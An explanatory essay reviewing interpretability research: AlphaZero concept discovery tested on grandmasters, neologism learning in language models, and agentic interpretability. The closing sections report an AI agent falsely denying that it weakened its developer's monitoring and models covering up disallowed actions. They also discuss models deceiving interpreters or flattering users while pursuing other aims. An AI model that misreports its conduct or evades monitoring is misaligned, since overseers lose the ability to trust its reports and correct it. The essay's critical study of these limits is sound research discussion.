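In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find new chess concepts in AlphaZero that people could learn. Kim was the senior author of the paper, which first appeared as a preprint in 2023. The team had no examples of these concepts, so they used AlphaZero's choices instead.

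Kim and her colleagues started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, which means the stronger one should score about 61% of the points in games between them. A concept that explains such a disagreement probably appeared late in training, so it is unlikely to be a beginner's idea.

For each position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rates as worse. The researchers recorded the network's activations along a preferred line, z⁺, and a worse one, z⁻, and looked for a concept vector v that scores the preferred line higher at every step t:

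minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Minimising the sum of absolute values makes v sparse, meaning most of its entries are zero. A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as written, so in practice the preferred line has to score higher by some margin. Suppose a layer has two units, with activations of (3, 1) on the preferred line and (1, 2) on the worse one, and the margin is 1. Then v has to satisfy 2v₁ − v₂ ≥ 1. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is v = (0.5, 0), which uses only the first unit.

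This is a convex optimisation problem, so a solver can't get stuck on a solution that is only better than its neighbours. The team added extra lines of worse play that branch off later, which rules out more of the accidental solutions. They also reversed the inequality to find plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. They dropped pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally.

The team searched two layers where AlphaZero's games seemed to contain more than human games do. In layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those from human games in 7,857. The team treats the number of directions as a rough proxy for the number of concepts, but it is a very rough one, because an extra direction may not correspond to any idea a player would recognise.

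Most of the vectors were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept each vector represented. For each vector, they collected positions that fit it, called prototypes. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of these prototypes. They trained this student to imitate the final version on some prototypes and tested it on others. A control student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

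The students trained on prototypes also did better than the control on random positions. Prototypes may therefore be good training material regardless of the concept they are supposed to illustrate.

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from a limited number of directions found in human games, and then from the same number found in AlphaZero's games:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

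Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave a smaller error than human games for every number of directions they allowed. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original vectors. A concept that passes this filter fits AlphaZero's play better than human play, but some human may still have had the idea before. The researchers accept that novelty in chess is partly subjective.

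### The test with four grandmasters

Kim told her Stanford audience that the team planned to teach Carlsen, and she liked that he would have to solve puzzles rather than just praise the work. But the participants named in the preprint were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held a world championship title of some kind. Kim also said the team would explain each concept to Carlsen, but the four grandmasters were shown only positions and AlphaZero's moves, without explanations or labels.

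Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved a set of puzzles, then saw the same puzzles again with the lines AlphaZero preferred, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last phases and counted an answer as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

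| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further, to attack a knight. Black pushes a pawn to drive the bishop away, and it retreats to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour weakens the black king by drawing the pawn forward, though it looks like a wasted move. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, whereas without the pawn's advance White would be lost. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster's score on puzzles for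 this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

Another puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues concede that it's unclear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. They tried to place the concept by linking its vector to those of known concepts, such as control of space. But they have no definition of it in words, so if a grandmaster did learn it, nobody can yet say what the grandmaster learned. They suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term.

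The scores are encouraging but weak evidence. If each player had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have improved one time in 16. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. With eight gains, three ties and two losses adding up to 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives at least 0.32. If the standard error is 0.32, the average gain is still more than twice as large, but the 13 results came from only four players and so are not really independent.

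The bigger weakness is that the paper describes no comparison group. Some of the gain could come from practice with this type of puzzle. The researchers mention that seeing AlphaZero's lines may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves in general. They think top players are less susceptible to this because they already search for such moves, which is plausible but untested. The players could also have learned to guess what AlphaZero would do without understanding why, since agreement with AlphaZero was the only measure of success. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They gave each player different concepts so that they could try out more of them, which was a sensible way to explore but kept them from comparing a player who had studied a concept with one who hadn't.

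### Learning from game programs without opening them up

Better evidence that people can learn from superhuman programs comes from Go. According to *Computers and chess masters*, an article about AI and elite players, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of players' decisions was fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning came out in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by two points in under two years, with the largest gains among younger players. Shin and colleagues compared Go players who had access to such a program with players in the Korean Army who did not. Only those with access improved significantly, which makes it much harder to attribute the gains to practice or a general trend.

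The improvement seems to have lasted. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* covers 31,559 human games from 2016 to 2024. It describes these programs as ubiquitous in serious study and says both amateurs and professionals have become noticeably better as a result. Some of this is surely copying, because human moves have matched the programs' choices much more often since 2017. But Shin's team also found more new moves in human games, and greater novelty was associated with better decisions. However, *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, which cites the grandmaster study, calls games a rare example of machine-discovered strategies shaping how people solve problems.

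These Go players could study a program's moves and its evaluations of positions, and they improved without concept vectors or anyone examining the program's activations. So the grandmasters might have gained just as much from any set of difficult positions shown with AlphaZero's moves.

Concept extraction could still help by choosing which positions to study. A program can produce far more good moves than anyone has time to study, and a vector that picks out a dozen positions with a common idea might save a player months. Researchers could test this by giving one group of players positions chosen with concept vectors and another group equally hard positions chosen without them, showing both groups AlphaZero's moves, and comparing their progress. Schut and colleagues ran a similar comparison on their student networks, with random positions as the control, but not on people.

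## New words and conversation as ways to understand language models

When Kim's team could not say what two of AlphaZero's chess puzzles had in common, they suggested that a truly new concept may need a new term. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, make a similar proposal for language models. They start from Kim's picture of two overlapping circles, one for human concepts and one for machine concepts. They expect close study to reveal differences between human and machine concepts even where the circles seem to overlap, as with good code or the sentiment of a sentence.

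Interpretability then becomes a communication problem in which people have to convey their own concepts to machines and learn the machines' concepts. Hewitt and his co-authors think both tasks call for neologisms, new words that each stand for one such concept.

### The argument for new words

A useful word is neither too specific nor too general. Nobody has a word for the exact positions of the chairs around one particular table, because people would hardly ever use it. "Thing" is so broad that it conveys almost nothing. Hewitt and colleagues see the same trade-off in interpretability. Researchers can already write out every calculation a network performs, but that is too detailed to help them understand the network. The remark that AlphaZero readily gives up pieces for a better position is too vague to help anyone control or trust it.

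New words may also help prevent wishful thinking. OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network whose activation roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a sentiment neuron. A label like "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind people that the unit's concept only partly matches the human one.

One serious objection is that existing English words are enough. People often learn something new without coining a word for it, by combining familiar words into a longer description. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such a description may exist for any concept, but think it would often be too cumbersome. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe a house every time, and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't establish the claim in the paper's title, because people can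 understand a long description even if it's tedious.

Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen once machines are better than people at more things, despite the objection that it will close by itself as models grow. To those who would rather map every circuit in a network, they reply that neuroscientists have mapped all the neural connections of a small worm, *C. elegans*, and still don't meaningfully understand it.

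They also suggest that when saliency maps look the same for trained and untrained networks, as some do, the maps may still differ in ways that people and existing measures can't detect. Even if they do, a difference nobody can detect doesn't help someone using the map.

### How a model learns a new word

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up a vector called an embedding, which is the input to the first layer. The model then assigns a probability to each possible next token.

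Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, add a new token to a language model. Suppose they want a word for flattering answers. They start the new token with the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "single". They then add "Give me a ___ answer" to each of a large set of questions, with the new token in the blank. Each question comes with two answers, an ordinary one and a flattering one that a stronger model wrote on request. Training adjusts only the new embedding, so the model behaves exactly as it did before when a prompt doesn't contain the new word.

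Training tries to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(β(c − r)) − log σ(βc)

c is the change in the log-probability of the flattering answer since training began, and r is the same change for the ordinary answer. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a setting. At the start, c and r are both 0, so the loss is 0.69 + 0.69, or about 1.39. With β set to 0.2, if c rises to 2 and r falls to −3, the loss drops to 0.31 + 0.51, or about 0.83. The first term favours the flattering answer over the ordinary one. The second term stops training from doing this merely by making the ordinary answer less likely.

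The researchers next ask the model what the word means, which they call self-verbalization. They either ask for synonyms or use a twelve-question questionnaire, and a stronger model, Gemini, condenses the replies into a description. The model could be making up its replies, so they check them with a plug-in evaluation, replacing the new word in the prompt with the synonym or description and measuring whether the answers change in the same way.

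### Seven simple concepts

The team trained seven words for Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, with 2,100 examples each, and tested them on 100 new questions. They measured how much of the gap between the model's ordinary answers and the training examples each word closed:

gap closed = (result with the word − ordinary result) / (result in the training examples − ordinary result)

A score of 100% means the answers showed the concept as strongly as the training examples did. The table also gives scores for the descriptions and the best synonym. Another model rated flattery, refusal and wrongness from 1 to 10.

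| Concept | Ordinary answers | Training examples | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 778 words | 1,512 words | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 787 words | 90 words | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 42.9 sentences | 1.2 sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent "like" | 0.3% of words | 9.0% of words | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 1.6 | 8.5 | 103% | 100% | 33% |
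| Refusal | 1.3 | 9.1 | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 1.3 | 7.6 | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | | | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked very well except for long answers, where 36% means about 1,040 words. The descriptions did nearly as well on average, although the model's training included no descriptions of these words. For instance, when asked about the word for wrong answers, the model replied that such responses show a complete lack of understanding of the prompt.

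Some of this may not be self-knowledge. The questionnaire prompts also ask for an answer in the style of the new word, so the replies can display the behaviour as well as describe it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like", where Gemini may have noticed how often the word came up, in which case the description came from an outside observer.

The synonyms are even less convincing. For the new word meaning short answers, the model gave "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical", but that word's embedding had started as a copy of the one for "accurate". The new word for frequent use of "like" had started as a copy of "single", and the model gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Both sets seem to reflect the starting embeddings more than what the model learned, and the second set had almost no effect on the model's answers.

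In an informal experiment with a new word for single-sentence answers, the team asked Gemma for ten synonyms. One was "lack", an odd choice that nevertheless worked. When the team asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced Gemini-2.5-Flash's median length from 37 sentences to 4, although that model had never been trained on the new word. When asked for a lack answer about tiramisu, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers and added "Repeat".

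The team calls "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that seems unrelated when people read it but has a consistent effect on models. Not every strange word has this effect, since "record", another of the synonyms for single-sentence answers, closed none of the gap. But the team didn't ask people what they thought "a lack answer" meant, and some might well guess that it should leave things out.

### Harder concepts and combinations

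AxBench is a benchmark for steering language models towards more complicated concepts, such as words related to islands. A judge model scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: whether it expresses the concept, whether it is fluent and whether it follows the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, 3/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c), which is 0 if any of them is 0.

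The new words averaged between 1.54 and 1.91 on the five concepts the team tried, while Gemma without the concept never scored above 0.4. On four of the concepts, the new words matched or slightly beat the training answers. On the fifth, which had to do with payments, they scored 1.54 against 1.72. The training answers came from a prompt that described the concept in English, so the new words did about as well as plain English here.

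The team also trained three words together. One meant short, one meant containing more numbers, and the third, "likely", meant that Gemini would give the answer a higher probability than it gave a reference answer. They compared the words with few-shot prompting, using five examples in the prompt. Each score is the harmonic mean of the shares of answers that met each request.

| Request | Five examples in the prompt | New words |
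|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Numerical | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Likely | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Short and numerical | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Short and likely | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Numerical and likely | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| All three | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Examples in the prompt worked at least as well as the new words for anything a person could easily describe. The new words helped with "likely", which is hard to explain in English because it depends on another model's probabilities. This is the paper's best evidence for Kim's view that some concepts need new words, though it covers only one concept. With all three words in the prompt, fewer than half of the answers were short and fewer than half had more numbers.

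### Comparison with fine-tuning and ordinary prompts

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) repeated the method on another model, Mistral 7B, in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. They trained one word for answers under 50 words and another for answers suited to schoolchildren. They then fine-tuned the model on the same answers with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adds small adjustments to the weights. Each new word required training 4,096 numbers, while LoRA required about 3.4 million.

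For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap. Fine-tuning closed 86.9% going by the median, but the fine-tuned model's average answer was longer than the original model's because it sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit. For schoolchildren's answers, the new word closed 69.2% and fine-tuning closed 60.3%. Park and colleagues used the same training settings for both methods and did not search for the best settings for fine-tuning, so the comparison probably favors the new words.

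An ordinary prompt with the English instruction behind the training data closed 94.8% of the gap for short answers and 85.7% for schoolchildren's answers. Using both new words at once closed only 23.4% of the gap for the second concept.

Nearly all the concepts in these experiments began as English instructions, so it's no surprise that English can express them. Kim's larger claim is about concepts that originate in the model. The vocabulary paper includes one small experiment with such a concept. The researchers had an earlier Gemma model answer each question several times and score its own answers, then trained a new word on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for extremely "good" answers in this sense, Gemma scored them an average of 3.8 out of 5, against 3.2 for extremely "not good" ones. The "good" answers were effusive, and the "not good" reply to a request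 for a tiramisu recipe was a refusal on safety grounds. According to *Explaining AI explainability* (2025), an interview with Kim and her DeepMind colleague Neel Nanda, answers that are "good" in the model's sense also tend to avoid challenging the user's premise.

That is worth knowing about a model, but the researchers needed high-scoring and low-scoring answers to train the word, and someone could have compared the two sets directly. They did not test whether people learn more from the word than from the answers, which is much the same gap as in the study with grandmasters.

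### A model that helps people understand it

With TCAV, the person had to think of every question. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) instead propose agentic interpretability, a conversation of several turns in which the model actively helps a person understand it. To do this, the model builds a mental model of what the person knows and where they're confused, which helps the person form a better mental model of the LLM.

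The definition has three components:

- Proactive assistance: the model offers clarifications and suggests things to explore without waiting for a question.
- Multi-turn interaction: understanding builds up over a long exchange.
- Mutual mental models: the model keeps track of what the person understands and adapts its explanations, while the person learns how the model behaves.

Inspective interpretability methods open up a model and examine it as a passive object. Kim and colleagues don't want to replace these methods, and a conversation with the model could use the results they produce. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment.

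One of its examples is an imagined chess tutor, a version of AlphaZero built on a language model, that could give the explanations the four grandmasters never got. The tutor might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It could introduce a concept under a made-up name, "super_chess_37", set puzzles just beyond what the player can solve alone, and answer questions. In the 2025 interview, Kim also compared the model to a teacher, who teaches better by knowing what the student doesn't know.

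### Checking what the model teaches

Such a tutor would be difficult to test because the person's replies are part of the method, which Kim and colleagues call "human-entangled-in-the-loop". No two conversations are the same, so researchers would struggle to repeat an experiment or isolate the effect of one change.

Kim and colleagues propose to test what the person has learned by asking for predictions. Let f be a function that gives the right answer for a concept, such as whether the model would rate a response as good. The person sees a new input x and output y and predicts the answer, which the researchers compare with f(x, y). If the right answer isn't available, they can measure a later outcome, such as whether a chess player's rating goes up. They also suggest using language models in place of people during development. This would be cheap, but a lesson that works on a language model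 may not work on a person.

Prediction tests are especially important because, as the paper acknowledges, models often can't accurately explain their own behaviour. A model acting as a tutor might explain itself clearly and patiently but incorrectly, and the person might come away more confident. Kim and colleagues hope that the person's questions would help the two reach a correct explanation, but someone would still have to check it against the model's behaviour.

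Kim and colleagues concede that conversation may miss important behaviour in a model that tries to deceive people, and that inspective methods may suit high-stakes safety work better. They also suggest "open-model surgery", in which researchers question a model while changing its activations. A deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers can see inside it. This might expose some lies, but only if the researchers can interpret what they see, which is the problem interpretability research is meant to solve.

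An objection from January 2026 is that the approach assumes the model is already somewhat aligned, meaning its aims are compatible with the user's. A capable model with other aims could keep a person flattered and busy while it pursued them. Nanda, who co-authored the paper, has described similar limits. He said that the ideas were Kim's and that he had mostly helped with wording and framing. He found the ideas interesting but did not plan to work on them because he wanted to interpret models that might be deceptive. He also worried that a better understanding of human psychology could make models better at deceiving people.

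### The premises in 2026

Kim and colleagues urged researchers to act while models "remain largely cooperative" and most of their knowledge is not yet superhuman. Both premises look weaker now. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had falsely denied weakening the company's monitoring. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude and other AI systems have attempted to cover up disallowed actions. Models may still cooperate most of the time, but agentic interpretability depends on their answers to questions about their own conduct, and a false denial is a wrong answer to such a question.

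Models also write out less of their reasoning. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without doing so. Anthropic's interpretability team therefore sees a more urgent need for methods that inspect activations directly.

AI systems have now solved famous open problems in mathematics, which is evidence of superhuman knowledge, though most of what they know may still be within human reach. Such knowledge makes a good tutor more valuable but its lessons harder to check. A computer can verify a mathematical proof even if no person understands the idea behind it, but there is no comparable way to check a model's account of its own motives.

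Nanda's team at DeepMind responded differently to the limits of interpretability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues announced that they had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to solving specific safety problems. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described choosing tasks on today's models where researchers can measure whether a method helps. He had already given an example in the interview with Kim, where he said that a simple linear probe detected harmful intent far better than a sparse autoencoder, a more elaborate tool meant to split activations into recognisable concepts. Like Nanda, Kim is willing to do without a complete account of a network, and plug-in evaluation is the kind of practical test he favours. But Nanda's team judges a method by the safety problem it helps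 to solve, whereas Kim and her co-authors value people's understanding of models for its own sake.
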